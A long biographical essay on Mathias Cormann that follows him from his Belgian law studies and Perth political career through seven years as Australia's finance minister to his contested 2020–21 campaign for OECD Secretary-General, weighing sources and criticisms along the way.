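# Mathias Cormann: from Australian Finance Minister to OECD Secretary-General

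## Legal studies in Belgium, the move to Perth and entry to the Senate

Mathias Cormann is a Belgian-born Australian politician who has been Secretary-General of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) since 1 June 2021. Before that he sat in the Australian Senate for Western Australia from 2007 to 2020, and for the last seven years he was also Minister for Finance. The OECD is a Paris-based body of 38 countries that compares its members' policies and agrees on standards. Its governing body, the Council, consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission. The Council decides by consensus, so a proposal passes when no member blocks it. The Secretary-General runs the Secretariat, the permanent staff that does the research and supports the committees.

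### Belgium and Norwich

Cormann was born on 20 September 1970 in Eupen, in the German-speaking part of eastern Belgium, and grew up in Raeren, a village near the German border. In *Profile of Mathias Cormann*, a 2014 radio piece for the Australian broadcaster SBS, Emery put the number of German speakers in Belgium at about 100,000. Cormann was taught in German at primary school and for the first part of high school, which he finished in French. He then spent two years at university in French and three in Flemish.

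The French years were at Namur, where he took the first-stage law degree, and the Flemish ones at the Catholic University of Leuven, where he took the licentiate. (In the Parliament of Australia's *Former Senator the Hon Mathias Cormann*, the official biography, the first degree appears under "Notre Dame de Namur University", which is a university in California. The Belgian one had Notre-Dame in its own name at the time, so the slip is easy to understand.)

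English was the last language Cormann learned. At 23 he went to the University of East Anglia in Norwich to study law for a year under Erasmus, the European student exchange programme, although he did not speak English. He told Emery that he never had a formal lesson in English grammar and that in the early days he tried speaking French with an English accent.

Cormann entered politics before he finished university. According to *Mathias Cormann*, a timeline in The Standard newspaper, he won a seat on Raeren's municipal council at 21. Abjorensen (2018), in *The negotiator*, a profile for the magazine Inside Story, adds that he was active in the Christian Social Party and worked in Brussels as the first personal assistant to Mathieu Grosch, a member of the European Parliament. Grosch remembered him as intelligent and charismatic, "but also blessed with youthful impatience".

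Cormann (2020), in *Valedictory*, his farewell speech to the Senate, traced his convictions to the fall of the Berlin Wall, when he was a 19-year-old student. He argued that the two Germanys started out after the war with the same people, climate and geography. The west chose free enterprise, open trade and a social safety net, the east chose socialism, and after forty years their living standards were far apart. Cormann answered the objection that East Germans were poor because they lived under a dictatorship by arguing that the state became more autocratic because it had to hold on to people who wanted to leave.

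That explains the Wall better than it explains how East Germany began. East Germany was a one-party state under Soviet control from its founding in 1949, before its economy had much time to diverge from West Germany's, so comparing the two countries cannot separate the effects of the economic system from those of the political one. The timing of the speech also matters a little, because he gave it in October 2020, the month the government announced it would nominate him to lead the OECD, when it was useful to be on record praising open economies. But he had professed much the same values in his first speech thirteen years earlier, without mentioning Berlin, so there is no good reason to think he made them up for the occasion.

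### Starting again in Perth

Cormann first visited Perth for some weeks in 1994, went home to finish his legal training, and settled in Perth in July 1996, aged 25. His Belgian degrees did not allow him to practise law there. He said he would have needed two more years of university, on top of the six he had already done, which he attributed to a "comparatively protectionist" legal profession.

This is somewhat hard on the lawyers. Belgium has a civil-law system built on codes, while Western Australia has a common-law system built on precedent, and two years to learn the second is not an absurd demand. But he also recalled that by the mid-2000s the profession was going out of its way to bring in people from anywhere. The two legal systems were still just as different, so some of the barrier was probably a matter of choice.

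For a while Cormann worked as a gardener at Presbyterian Ladies' College, a private school in Perth. He applied to be an electorate officer for Alan Eggleston, a Liberal senator for Western Australia, but did not get an interview. He then rang the office of Chris Ellison, another Liberal senator for the state, who had just become chair of parliament's treaties committee. Cormann had studied some public international law, which seemed relevant to the committee's work, and he offered to work unpaid. Ellison took him on in October 1996 and gave him a paid job after two weeks.

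Emery and The Standard both report that Cormann helped the Liberals with an election in 1996. The federal election was in March, four months before he moved to Perth, so they may mean the state election that December.

From 1997 to 2000 Cormann was chief of staff to Rhonda Parker, who held the family and children's services portfolio in the state government. For nearly all of that time he was not yet an Australian citizen. He then advised the Premier, Richard Court, until Court's government lost office in 2001. He returned to work for Ellison, who was by then the federal Minister for Justice and Customs, until 2003.

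He then spent four years in business, all at HBF, a not-for-profit health insurer in Western Australia. He was its health services manager, then general manager of its Healthguard division, then acting general manager on the insurance side.

Cormann held party offices while working in these jobs, and the offices probably did more to get him into parliament. In 2000 he became senior vice-president of the Liberals' Perth division and joined the state council. He became a vice-president of the state party in 2003 and was its senior vice-president from 2004 to 2008. Business News' *Shaping the national agenda in Cormann's sights*, a profile from about 2012, reported that most observers traced his power base to these years. It also noted his closeness to Peter Collier, a state minister with a reputation as a "numbers man", someone who gathers votes for internal party ballots. Cormann himself saw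 party work as training in how to "develop, articulate and win an argument".

In 2020 Cormann told the Senate that when he arrived in 1996 he never thought he would end up in politics. That may well have been true that July, when he was looking for a law firm, but he had already been a councillor and a parliamentary assistant in Belgium, and within four years he held party office in Perth. Collier told Emery that his friend "had his heart set on federal politics" and made a very determined effort to get there.

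### Preselection, then a vacancy

The Senate is the upper house of Australia's federal parliament. A government needs a majority only in the lower house, the House of Representatives, but its bills have to pass both. Each of the six states has twelve senators with six-year terms, and normally half of them are elected at a time. The Liberals govern federally with the National Party as the Coalition, which in early 2007 was in its eleventh year in office under John Howard.

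Senate elections use proportional representation. When a state elects six senators, a candidate needs just over one seventh of the vote, about 14.3%, to win a seat. A party with 43% therefore wins three seats, which in practice go to the first three candidates on its list, or ticket. For the Western Australian Liberals in 2007, the top two places were safe, the third was winnable and the fourth offered almost no chance of a seat. Preselection, the party's internal vote on who stands and in what order, was therefore the contest that mattered most to a would-be senator.

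Ross Lightfoot, a sitting Liberal senator, wanted the third place. The election blog Poll Bludger (2007) reported in March that Lightfoot was seeking another six-year term at the age of 70 and faced a strong challenge from Cormann in a party vote on 28 April. According to Poll Bludger's *Idle speculation* (2007), Lightfoot announced his retirement the day before the vote, once it was clear that he would lose.

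On ABC television that day, he objected to an "inappropriate person" replacing him, without quite naming Cormann, and said others had "served the party longer" and "been in the country longer". Cormann had lived in Australia for less than eleven years, but he had held party office for seven of them, and length of residence was an odd objection when the party's members had just chosen him. The dispute was also factional. Poll Bludger linked Cormann, Ellison and Senator Ian Campbell to a pro-Howard camp in the state party, which allies of the veteran powerbroker Noel Crichton-Browne opposed.

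Howard had reportedly asked the state party to delay the preselection for as long as possible, because Lightfoot had threatened the year before to leave the Liberals and sit as an independent if the party dumped him in an "undignified" way. The Coalition then held 39 of the 76 Senate seats, and a tied vote fails, so one defection would have ended its majority.

About a week after his win, Cormann no longer needed the place. Campbell had lost his cabinet post in March over a meeting with the lobbyist and former Labor premier Brian Burke, and on 4 May he announced that he was leaving politics. Poll Bludger's *None of this actually has anything to do with the budget* (2007) described how fast the party moved to give Cormann the seat. Campbell's term ran to 2011, so Cormann would skip the coming election altogether. Party insiders had told The West Australian newspaper that his dominance had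 put other people off nominating for the third place, and that it made sense to seat him at once and look for a strong new candidate. (Abjorensen puts the vacancy "a few months" after Lightfoot's protest, which is too long.)

Cormann entered the Senate by filling a mid-term vacancy. Under section 15 of the Australian constitution, the parliament of the departing senator's state chooses a replacement to serve out the term, without a by-election. Since a 1977 amendment, the replacement has had to come from the same party, which in effect lets that party choose. Western Australia's parliament chose Cormann, a Liberal, on 19 June 2007, although Labor governed the state. He took his seat the next day.

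The third place on the Liberal ticket became available again, and it proved winnable. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Senators Elected for Western Australia* (2007) lists three Liberals among the six winners that year: David Johnston, Alan Eggleston, who had not given Cormann an interview, and Michaelia Cash. Cormann first faced the voters on 21 August 2010, after more than three years in the Senate. That is a long time for a legislator to serve without being elected, but the rule for filling Senate vacancies allows it. The rule preserves the party balance that voters chose but gives them no say over who fills the seat.

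### The bar on dual citizens

Migrants also faced section 44 of the constitution, which disqualifies citizens of a foreign power from standing for or sitting in federal parliament. For years few people paid it much attention, but in July 2017 two Greens senators resigned within days of each other after finding that they were still citizens of the countries where they were born. One of them, Scott Ludlam, had won the last of the six Western Australian seats in 2007. Every member of parliament with a foreign background now had to explain their citizenship.

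The Minister for Finance's *Senator Cormann's Citizenship* (2017) gives the date he became an Australian citizen as 26 January 2000, Australia Day. Under Belgian law at the time, anyone who voluntarily took another nationality lost Belgian nationality automatically and immediately, so he did not have to renounce it. He also checked this with Belgian authorities in Australia before he nominated for preselection. This account comes from his own office, but it rests on a rule of Belgian law that anyone could look up, and his case never went to the High Court, unlike several others that year.

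### The first speech

Cormann's first Senate speech, on 15 August 2007, is the best evidence of what he believed before he had any office to defend. OpenAustralia (2007) republishes the transcript from Hansard, the official record of debates. His general views were conventional for a Liberal: free enterprise, individual freedom, personal responsibility, reward for effort, low taxes and less regulation. He also supported the constitutional monarchy and noted that Belgium has one too.

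He spent much more time on Western Australia. He called himself "a committed federalist" and said that people in his state get nervous when others talk about centralising power. He said the mining boom had left the state short of workers of every kind, "even short of lawyers", and he wanted an immigration programme that allowed for the different needs of each region. He defended the Howard government's individual workplace agreements against Labor's plan to abolish them.

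His most specific complaint was about the goods and services tax (GST), which the federal government collects and shares out among the states. Citing a school of thought, he compared the formula to a large welfare programme because it took money from growing areas such as his own and gave it to declining ones, which discouraged people from moving to where the jobs were. His argument was about efficiency, and he did not address the usual reply about equity, that people in poorer states should get comparable public services.

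On climate change, he argued that Australia could contribute most by exporting more gas and uranium, because each unit sold to China would displace dirtier fuel there. The argument depends on the gas replacing coal rather than adding to China's total energy use, and he offered no evidence that it would. He defended the decision not to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions. He called the government's planned emissions trading scheme, with offsets for trade-exposed industries, "a positive and sensible approach", but warned against measures that ignored Western Australia's position.

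### In opposition, 2007 to 2013

Labor won the election that November, and Cormann spent almost six years in opposition. His first front-bench job, from September 2008, was shadow parliamentary secretary for health administration. In late 2009 he and other frontbenchers resigned in protest at Liberal leader Malcolm Turnbull's plan to back Labor's version of emissions trading. The revolt led to Tony Abbott replacing Turnbull as leader.

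Cormann had not strictly contradicted himself, since he had praised a different emissions trading scheme and attached conditions. Still, going from welcoming one scheme to helping unseat a leader over another was a large shift in two years. On 8 December 2009, a week after taking over as leader, Abbott promoted him to shadow minister for employment participation, apprenticeships and training. From September 2010 he was shadow assistant treasurer and shadow minister for financial services and superannuation, Australia's system of compulsory retirement saving.

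He also chaired two Senate select committees, one on fuel and energy from 2008 to 2010 and one on the scrutiny of new taxes from 2010 to 2011. By 2012 his main subjects were Labor's mining tax and carbon tax. The mining tax was also a home-state issue for him, since he estimated that 99% of the revenue would come from Western Australia. Business News reported that some observers credited him with pushing the state Liberals in 2010 to be more combative towards the federal government, a claim he declined to discuss.

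Much of Cormann's daily work was in Senate estimates, hearings at which senators question ministers and officials about spending line by line. He later called them "the ultimate on-the-job university-level training". Public servants who had faced him there told Abjorensen that he was persistent and clearly well prepared. When the Coalition won the election of September 2013, Abbott chose him as Minister for Finance over Andrew Robb, who had held the portfolio in opposition.

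## Minister for Finance, 2013 to 2020

Cormann was Minister for Finance from 18 September 2013 to 30 October 2020, longer than anyone before him. He served under three prime ministers, Tony Abbott, Malcolm Turnbull and Scott Morrison, and worked with three Treasurers, Joe Hockey, Morrison and Josh Frydenberg. He deserves only part of the credit and blame for the government's budget record, although he was the only person to hold a senior economic post for the whole period.

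### What the finance minister controls

Australia has two ministers for work that many countries give to a single finance minister. The Treasurer runs economic policy and taxation and presents the annual budget. The Minister for Finance oversees spending and administration, and his department checks the cost of other ministers' proposals and maintains the rules on how agencies award grants and contracts. Both ministers sit on cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee, which decides which proposals to fund, and they jointly issue the Final Budget Outcome, the official accounts for each financial year (July to June).

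As finance minister, Cormann alone controlled a reserve that the annual spending law provides for urgent needs the budget did not foresee. In August 2017 he used it to set aside $122 million for a postal survey on same-sex marriage, after the Senate had refused to approve a compulsory vote. Opponents challenged this in the High Court and lost. Cormann personally opposed same-sex marriage, but he voted to legalise it after the survey came out in favour. In *Cormann doesn't deserve Finance portfolio back* (Chalmers, 2018), Labor's finance spokesman counted the survey's eventual cost of $80 million as waste.

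Cormann was also Special Minister of State from December 2015 to July 2016, from November 2017 to August 2018, and from May 2019 until he left. The role covers electoral matters and parliamentarians' expenses. On 20 December 2017 he became government leader in the Senate, which put him in line to act as prime minister for a few days in February 2018, when Turnbull was in Washington and the two more senior ministers were also away. He said in a press transcript, *Doorstop Mural Hall* (Cormann, 2018), that he had used the extra attention to argue for business tax cuts.

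### The budget, year by year

The usual measure of the Australian budget is the underlying cash balance, which is cash received minus cash paid out, excluding the earnings of the Future Fund, a government investment fund. The figures below are in billions of Australian dollars and come from *Final Budget Outcome 2019-20* (Frydenberg and Cormann, 2020).

| Year | Receipts | Payments | Underlying cash balance | Net debt at year's end |
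|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 360.3 | 406.4 | −48.5 | 209.6 |
| 2014–15 | 378.3 | 412.1 | −37.9 | 245.8 |
| 2015–16 | 386.9 | 423.3 | −39.6 | 303.5 |
| 2016–17 | 409.9 | 439.4 | −33.2 | 322.3 |
| 2017–18 | 446.9 | 452.7 | −10.1 | 342.0 |
| 2018–19 | 485.3 | 478.1 | −0.7 | 373.6 |
| 2019–20 | 469.4 | 549.6 | −85.3 | 491.2 |

The Coalition and Labor disagreed about who was responsible for the 2013-14 deficit. Hockey and Cormann (2014), in *2013-14 Final Budget Outcome*, called the result a report card on Labor, which had once forecast a surplus of $5.4 billion for that year. Burke, then the opposition's finance spokesman, replied in *BREAKING NEWS* that the Coalition had governed for 75% of the year and that the deficit had grown by $18.4 billion since the independent forecast before the election. Nearly half of that growth came from the new government's decision to pay the Reserve Bank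 $8.8 billion, which Labor singled out in SBS's *Swan's budget "only" $30b out*. But Labor was responsible for the $30.1 billion deficit already in the independent forecast.

Over the next five years the deficit almost disappeared. Most of the improvement came from revenue, which rose from 22.5% of GDP to 24.9%, while payments fell from about 25.4% to 24.6%. Revenue depends on the economy and on tax policy, for which the Treasurer is responsible.

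Cormann's record looks better on spending. After inflation, payments per person were almost the same in 2018–19 as in 2013–14. Excluding the Reserve Bank payment, which raised the 2013–14 total, they rose by about 2.4% over the five years. The government did restrain spending, which was Cormann's job, though he shared it with the rest of cabinet.

*Budget back to balance for the first time since 2007-08* (Cormann and Frydenberg, 2019) presented the $690 million deficit of 2018–19 as a return to balance. The deficit rounded to zero as a share of the economy. According to SBS, Labor replied that the result depended on high iron ore prices and a $4.6 billion underspend on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disability support. Had the scheme spent that money, the deficit would have been about $5.3 billion. Cormann answered that spending on the scheme had doubled in a year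 and that the government was rolling it out as fast as it could.

Before the May 2019 election, the Department of Finance's *Fiscal outlook* (2019) forecast a surplus of $7.1 billion for 2019–20. By December the forecast had fallen to $5.0 billion. The pandemic turned the expected surplus into a deficit of $85.3 billion. Payments were $57.7 billion above the December forecast, $35.0 billion of which went on the JobKeeper wage subsidy and cash payments to employers. Receipts were $33.1 billion below the forecast.

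No finance minister could have avoided a large deficit that year, and it would be unfair to blame Cormann for it. But it would be too generous to credit him with the forecast surplus, and he never delivered one in his seven years as minister. The forecast surplus was about 1% of payments, and in early February 2020, with bushfires and the virus already hurting the economy, he would say only that the last official update had the budget on track.

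Chalmers's other main charge was that net debt had doubled in five years. It had more than doubled, from $159.6 billion in June 2013 to $342.0 billion in June 2018. But debt keeps growing while the budget is in deficit, and a new government cannot close a $30 billion deficit immediately. Separating the effects of the government's choices from what it inherited would require splitting each change in the budget balance into policy decisions and other factors, as the Parliamentary Budget Office does when it analyses budget updates. Even that would not separate one minister's decisions from cabinet's.

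### Two tax bills in 2018

Cormann's own skill shows more clearly in the Senate. In mid-2018 the Coalition held 31 of the 76 seats, and a bill needed 39 votes to pass when every senator was present. Labor and the Greens held 35 seats, so when both opposed a bill, Cormann had to win over eight of the other ten senators.

The first bill cut personal income tax in three stages. The first stage helped low and middle earners, and the last, years later, flattened the tax scale and did most for people on higher incomes. Centre Alliance, which had two senators, wanted the last stage removed. The government refused to split the package, so the crossbench could reject that stage only by also rejecting the tax cuts for low and middle earners. Centre Alliance dropped its demand and voted for the package, as did One Nation's two senators, and it passed on 21 June.

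The second bill was meant to extend a company tax cut to large firms. In 2017 Cormann had already got the cut passed for businesses with a turnover of up to $50 million. Pauline Hanson, One Nation's leader, agreed in March 2018 to support the extension but withdrew her support in May. With her party and Centre Alliance opposed, he could get at most 37 votes.

SBS's *Finance Minister Mathias Cormann spent $37,000 on flights in one day* reports that the day after the income tax vote, he took a defence jet from Canberra to Adelaide to continue lobbying crossbenchers, then flew on to Perth. It was the only one of 193 bookings of such aircraft in that half-year with a single passenger. The ABC, which broke the story, reported that no commercial flights were available for the journey, and his colleague Dan Tehan defended the trip as official business within the rules. Sarah Hanson-Young, a Greens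 senator, doubted that it would "pass the pub test". The rules allowed the trip, but it was a lot of money for a meeting that changed no votes.

The government offered to exclude the big banks, but the Senate defeated the bill on 22 August. In *Joint Press Conference* (Cormann, Turnbull and Morrison, 2018), Cormann said that day that the government had "left no stone unturned" and that he was personally disappointed. He argued that families can get ahead only if employers are competitive, and that large firms also buy from millions of small ones. He also said big business needed to do more to make Australians understand its contribution.

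The structure of the two bills mattered as well as the politics. Refusing to split a package works when the other side badly wants part of it, as the crossbench wanted the tax cuts for low and middle earners in June. By August, the popular part of the company tax plan, the cut for small business, had been law for more than a year, so Cormann had little left to bundle with the rest.

### The leadership spill of August 2018

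The company tax defeat came during a leadership spill, a vote by a party's members of parliament on whether to replace their leader. Turnbull's government had a majority of one in the lower house and had long trailed in the polls.

Turnbull expected a challenge from Peter Dutton, the home affairs minister and a leading conservative. On Tuesday 21 August, he declared the leadership vacant without warning and beat Dutton by 48 votes to 35. Cormann voted for Turnbull.

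On Wednesday, at the press conference about company tax, a journalist asked Cormann whether he could rule out switching his support to Dutton. Cormann first called the question hypothetical, but when pressed he said of Turnbull, "I will continue to serve him loyally into the future." Later that day he told Turnbull privately that most Liberal members no longer supported him.

On Thursday morning Cormann said so publicly alongside fellow ministers Michaelia Cash and Mitch Fifield, and all three resigned from cabinet. InDaily's *I will not stand* (2018) quotes his explanation that he could not ignore five cabinet colleagues who had told him they backed Dutton on Tuesday. He also said Dutton had the best chance of winning the next election. Turnbull replied that he would call a meeting only if a majority of the party's members signed a request, and that he would not stand if they then voted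 for a spill.

On Friday the request arrived with exactly the 43 signatures required, including those of Cormann, Cash and Fifield. The spill motion passed by 45 votes to 40. Julie Bishop, the foreign minister, was eliminated in the first round of the leadership ballot. In the second round, Morrison beat Dutton, whom Cormann supported, by 45 to 40. Morrison kept Cormann as finance minister.

The NZ Herald calculated that if the three ministers had stayed with Turnbull, the motion would have failed by 43 to 42. Without them, the petition would have had only 40 names, and Turnbull need not have called the meeting. A few months later, Cormann told Leigh Sales in an *ABC TV* interview, "I do not accept that I was instrumental" (Cormann, 2018), which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

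Cormann's evidence on Thursday was also weaker than it sounded. The five colleagues had voted for Dutton on Tuesday, so they were already among his 35 votes, and Turnbull had said on Wednesday that the cabinet ministers in that group had since promised him their loyalty. Cormann may well have known of other members who were changing sides. But on the available numbers, Turnbull lost his majority only when Cormann and the other two withdrew their support.

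Turnbull says Cormann betrayed him. In *Press Statement* (2018), delivered on his last day in office, Turnbull blamed a "determined insurgency" in the party and the media, and named Dutton and Abbott. InDaily's *Were they worried we’d win?* (2018) reported that by November he counted Cormann among the insurgency's leaders. In his memoir, Turnbull called Cormann's treachery "the worst and most hurtful", because he had come to see Cormann as a trusted friend.

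Cormann has always denied plotting. Soon after the spill he texted Turnbull that he had genuinely backed him until events made the position "irretrievable", and that he was very sorry. Turnbull replied that Cormann had been "weak and treacherous", according to The New Daily's *Mathias Cormann spurns Turnbull's 'weak and treacherous' jibe* (2020). When the exchange became public, Cormann defended himself on radio (Cormann, 2020, *ABC* transcript). He said that Turnbull had surprised everyone by calling the Tuesday ballot, and that after the result someone had to settle the matter that week. He argued that running away would have been the weak choice and that voters had endorsed the decision at the 2019 election.

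The first part of this argument is reasonable. There is no public evidence that Cormann planned the challenge, and a prime minister who survived by 43 to 42 would probably have faced another one soon. The election is a poor defence, though, because voters endorsed Morrison and Cormann had voted for Dutton.

The two men also dispute what was said in private. Turnbull claimed that Cormann had urged him to "give in to the terrorists" at the height of the crisis, and had once described Morrison as untrustworthy. Cormann denied the remark about Morrison and said he remembered events very differently. In The New Daily's *‘Odious comments’* (2020), Turnbull responded with an exact time, 4.39pm on 17 February 2017. That was eighteen months before the spill, so it cannot refer to the "terrorists" remark, but it may refer to the one about Morrison.

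### The sports grants affair

In early 2020 Cormann had to defend spending by his colleague Bridget McKenzie, who had overseen a $100 million programme of grants to sports clubs before the 2019 election. The Auditor-General found that the awards were biased towards marginal seats. McKenzie resigned over a related but narrower matter. Fran Kelly of ABC radio put it to Cormann that in the last round McKenzie had ignored 73% of the recommendations from Sport Australia, which assessed the applications.

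Cormann replied that ministers are entitled to make the final decision and that he had seen neither the recommendations nor McKenzie's choices. He also pointed out that Sport Australia, as a corporate body, fell outside the Commonwealth's grants rules, so the usual checks did not apply. His own portfolio covered those rules, however, and the gap had existed throughout his time as Finance Minister. He said the government would act on the gap. Asked whether he was comfortable with how McKenzie had decided, he said it was hard to second-guess her after the event.

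### Wages, markets and the pandemic

In office, Cormann kept to the free-market views of his first speech. He told Sales that governments seeking "equality of outcomes" end up with weaker countries and poorer people.

In March 2019, Cormann told Sky News that flexibility in wage growth was a deliberate design feature of the Australian economy, a remark that followed him longer than any other. He argued that if wages can adjust when business is weak, employers have less need to lay people off. Labor and the unions treated this as an admission that the government wanted low pay. He had defended flexible wages, not low ones, and most economists would accept some version of his argument. But wages had been growing at little more than 2% a year, and his remark implied to people who had waited years for a decent rise that the system was working as intended.

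Two months later, in *Sky News AM Agenda*, Cormann (2019) declined to say whether the new minimum wage was right. He said the Fair Work Commission sets it independently, just as the Reserve Bank sets interest rates. The comparison is a little too convenient, since governments can argue for a bigger increase in their submissions to the commission.

In April 2020 Virgin Australia, the country's second-largest airline, asked the government for an emergency loan and was refused. At least 10,000 jobs were at risk. Cormann said on breakfast television that rescuing the company was first a matter for its owners, who included Singapore Airlines and Etihad (Cormann 2020, *Channel 7*). Virgin could use JobKeeper like any other employer, he said, but the government would not pick individual firms to save. He wanted a second airline to survive and expected private investors to provide it. The American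 investment firm Bain Capital bought Virgin later that year and kept it flying, with about 3,000 fewer staff.

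## The contest to lead the OECD, 2020 to 2021

On 8 October 2020 the Australian government announced that it would nominate Cormann to succeed Ángel Gurría, the Mexican who had led the OECD since 2006. Morrison (2020), in *Nomination of Senator Mathias Cormann for the position of OECD Secretary-General*, called it the country's most important nomination to a major international body in decades. Cormann left the ministry on 30 October, two days before nominations closed, and the Senate on 6 November. He then campaigned as a private citizen with the government's support.

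### How the members choose

The Council had settled the procedure in 2016. According to the timeline that the OECD published, the ambassadors endorsed a four-member selection committee on 3 August 2020. Christopher Sharrock, the British ambassador, chaired it as Dean of Ambassadors, and the other three came from Luxembourg, Mexico and Japan. (The Mexican member, Sybel Galván, was Dean by 2025 and led the consultations on Cormann's second term, as the OECD (2025) reported.)

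Sharrock called for nominations on 1 September, and the members had two months to respond. Between 1 and 11 December, each candidate presented to the ambassadors by video and took their questions. From 7 January to 8 March, Sharrock consulted the members one at a time, in confidence, and reported to all of them after each round. CSIS's *The OECD Selects Mathias Cormann as Next Secretary-General* (2021), an analysis from a Washington think tank, counted five rounds. The OECD (2020) had expected to finish by the end of February, so the process finished about two weeks late.

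The Council's 37 countries decide by consensus, and they narrowed the field of ten candidates by elimination. Sharrock found out privately how much support each candidate had, and the weakest withdrew before anyone had to reject them openly. The first two left in January. Inside Trade's *U.S., Canadian, Swedish candidates remain after first cuts in OECD race* (2021) quoted a sentence from the chair's report that recorded only a withdrawal. But an Estonian foreign ministry spokeswoman said in ERR News' *Kaljulaid through to second round of OECD leadership election* (2021) that the two had received the least support.

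Any member could also object to a candidate. The Lowy Institute's *The US and the next leader of the OECD* (2021) observed that the United States could block a candidate but not impose one. Under the consensus rule, the same was formally true of every member, including small ones such as Luxembourg. A candidate therefore needed wide support and no firm opposition from any government.

### From ten candidates to two

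Modern Diplomacy's *OECD announces candidates for next Secretary-General* (2020) reproduced the official list of ten. Eight of them had gone by 1 March.

| Candidate | Nominated by | Background | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimír Dlouhý | Czech Republic | Former industry minister | Withdrew by 13 January |
| Michał Kurtyka | Poland | Climate minister | Withdrew by 13 January |
| Christopher Liddell | United States | Adviser to President Trump | Withdrew 19 January |
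| Kersti Kaljulaid | Estonia | President of Estonia | Withdrew 26 January |
| William Morneau | Canada | Former finance minister | Left between 19 January and 10 February |
| Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen | Denmark | Deputy Secretary-General of the OECD | Out by 10 February |
| Philipp Hildebrand | Switzerland | BlackRock vice-chairman, former central banker | Withdrew 25 February |
| Anna Diamantopoulou | Greece | Former EU commissioner | Withdrew by 1 March |
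| Cecilia Malmström | Sweden | Former EU trade commissioner | Runner-up, 12 March |
| Mathias Cormann | Australia | Former finance minister | Appointed 15 March |

Candidates withdrew for different reasons. Liddell left the race after the riot at the US Capitol, when the incoming Biden administration was unlikely to support a Trump adviser. Kaljulaid said in ERR News' *Kersti Kaljulaid withdraws OECD candidacy* (2021) that several countries did not want someone who could start only after her presidential term ended. Knudsen, the internal candidate, was popular among diplomats, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump adviser, Europe trade fighter to vie for OECD top job*, but he had left the race by the time Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Leadership Race Narrows With Danish Candidate Dropping Out* (2021) listed the last four candidates.

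Hildebrand's withdrawal may have mattered more than most (Bloomberg Tax, *Race for OECD Top Job Narrows as Hildebrand Drops Out*, 2021). The Lowy Institute had described him as a possible compromise for the Europeans. Diamantopoulou withdrew within days of him, saying she wanted to "facilitate consensus" (Bloomberg, *OECD race narrows as Diamantopoulou bows out*, 2021).

### Australia's campaign

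Cormann campaigned on pandemic recovery, anti-corruption work, climate action and closer engagement with the Asia-Pacific. His emphasis on the Asia-Pacific set him apart, since none of the other nine candidates came from that region. He also promised to work for an international agreement on taxing digital companies.

Australia campaigned hard for Cormann. Nine people in the foreign ministry ran the campaign, according to CSIS, and Morrison raised Cormann's candidacy with Joe Biden in the call congratulating Biden on his election. Labor supported the bid on the principle of backing any Australian who seeks such a post. The Greens did not, and their leader, Adam Bandt, wrote to the heads of every other OECD country to criticise Cormann's climate record.

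Cormann's travel caused the most controversy in Australia. The Department of Defence's *Schedule of Special Purpose Flights* (2021) shows that an air force Falcon jet left Canberra for his trip on 7 November, brought him back on 9 December and took him home to Perth the next day. He visited fifteen member countries during the trip, twelve of them European. The listed flights, including a few without him on board, took about 90 hours and cost A$379,463. That figure covers only the additional cost of using the aircraft, not hotels or the salaries of the people working on the campaign.

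According to The New Daily's *Cormann's COVID Contiki*, Morrison's defence was that commercial flights were not practical and that Cormann "would have got COVID" on them. Peter Dutton added that lobbying for such posts always costs money, and the government pointed to the millions Labor had spent winning a seat on the UN Security Council. Labor's Tanya Plibersek suggested using Zoom instead. Critics also noted that the former senator Natasha Stott Despoja had just won a place on a UN committee after campaigning almost entirely by video call.

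Morrison overstated the risk, as plenty of people flew commercially that winter without catching the virus. Still, a tour of this length would have been very difficult on reduced schedules, and Stott Despoja was competing for one of several seats rather than a single post. Cormann may not have needed to travel at all, since the OECD itself was interviewing by video, but the tour makes more sense given the elimination system. Denmark and Switzerland had their own candidates in November, so Cormann was unlikely to be their first preference. But most candidates were going to drop out, and their supporters would then need somebody else to back.

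### The climate case against him

The most organised opposition came from climate campaigners. Greenpeace Australia Pacific's *Letter to Ambassador Christopher Sharrock* (2021), dated 4 March, asked the selection committee not to choose Cormann. Most of its 29 signatories were heads of organisations, and a few were academics or other individuals. Friends of the Earth's *Selection of OECD Secretary-General* (2021), a shorter letter, followed on 8 March. The campaigners' case depended on his record being bad, on that record indicating how he would lead, and on the job being powerful enough for his leadership to matter.

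On 17 July 2014 the government abolished Labor's carbon price and did not replace it with another price on emissions. Cormann called the scheme "an act of economic self-harm", and DW's *New OECD chief's checkered climate record* (2021) reported that he had also called carbon pricing a "very expensive hoax". In 2015 parliament, with Labor's support, cut the 2020 target for large-scale renewable power from 41,000 to 33,000 gigawatt-hours. The government also closed the Climate Commission, an advisory body, and tried to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank that lends to clean energy projects, but the Senate would not agree.

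Reuters and DW overstated Cormann's role when they wrote that he abolished the carbon price, since he was one member of a cabinet that had promised to repeal it. His Senate votes are also weak evidence of his own views, because Australian senators nearly always vote with their party. But in 2009 he resigned from the front bench rather than support emissions trading, which his leader backed, so it is hard to believe that he was only following the party line.

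In 2017, when the bank Westpac restricted its lending to coal projects, Cormann called the decision "very, very disappointing". In early 2020 he called Labor's goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 "reckless and irresponsible". He told students who went on strike over the climate to "stick to school", according to *NGOs Slam OECD Candidate's 'Terrible' Climate Record*, a report by the news agency AFP carried by Naharnet.

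Some of the charges were weaker. Friends of the Earth accused his government of taking no action for more than a decade, but it had been in office for only seven and a half years. The Greenpeace letter cited an IMF estimate that Australia's "post-tax" fossil fuel subsidies came to US$29 billion a year. Besides the government payments that most people would understand as subsidies, this measure counts pollution damage that fuel prices do not cover, so part of the figure repeats the criticism that Australia had no carbon price.

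Cormann gave his fullest defence of his climate record in The New Daily's *Mathias Cormann defends climate change record as backlash to OECD job bid* (2021). He argued that effective action has to be ambitious and globally coordinated, a view he said he had held since his first Senate speech in 2007. He called the Paris Agreement targets a foundation to build on. He said that as Secretary-General he would help countries reach global net zero by 2050, each by its own means, and that Australia could contribute by exporting hydrogen. He told AFP that the OECD could identify market-based policies that cut emissions while keeping energy affordable.

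The 2007 speech does little to support his case. It treated emissions as a global problem, but it also defended staying out of the Kyoto Protocol, the coordinated global effort at the time.

Cormann seems to have changed his position on net zero. He had good reason to, because many of the governments choosing the Secretary-General had adopted the target he used to attack. He could argue that a global goal does not bind every country to the same date, but if Australia were still emitting when the world reached net zero, other countries would have to offset its emissions, and few would volunteer to do that for one of the richest countries.

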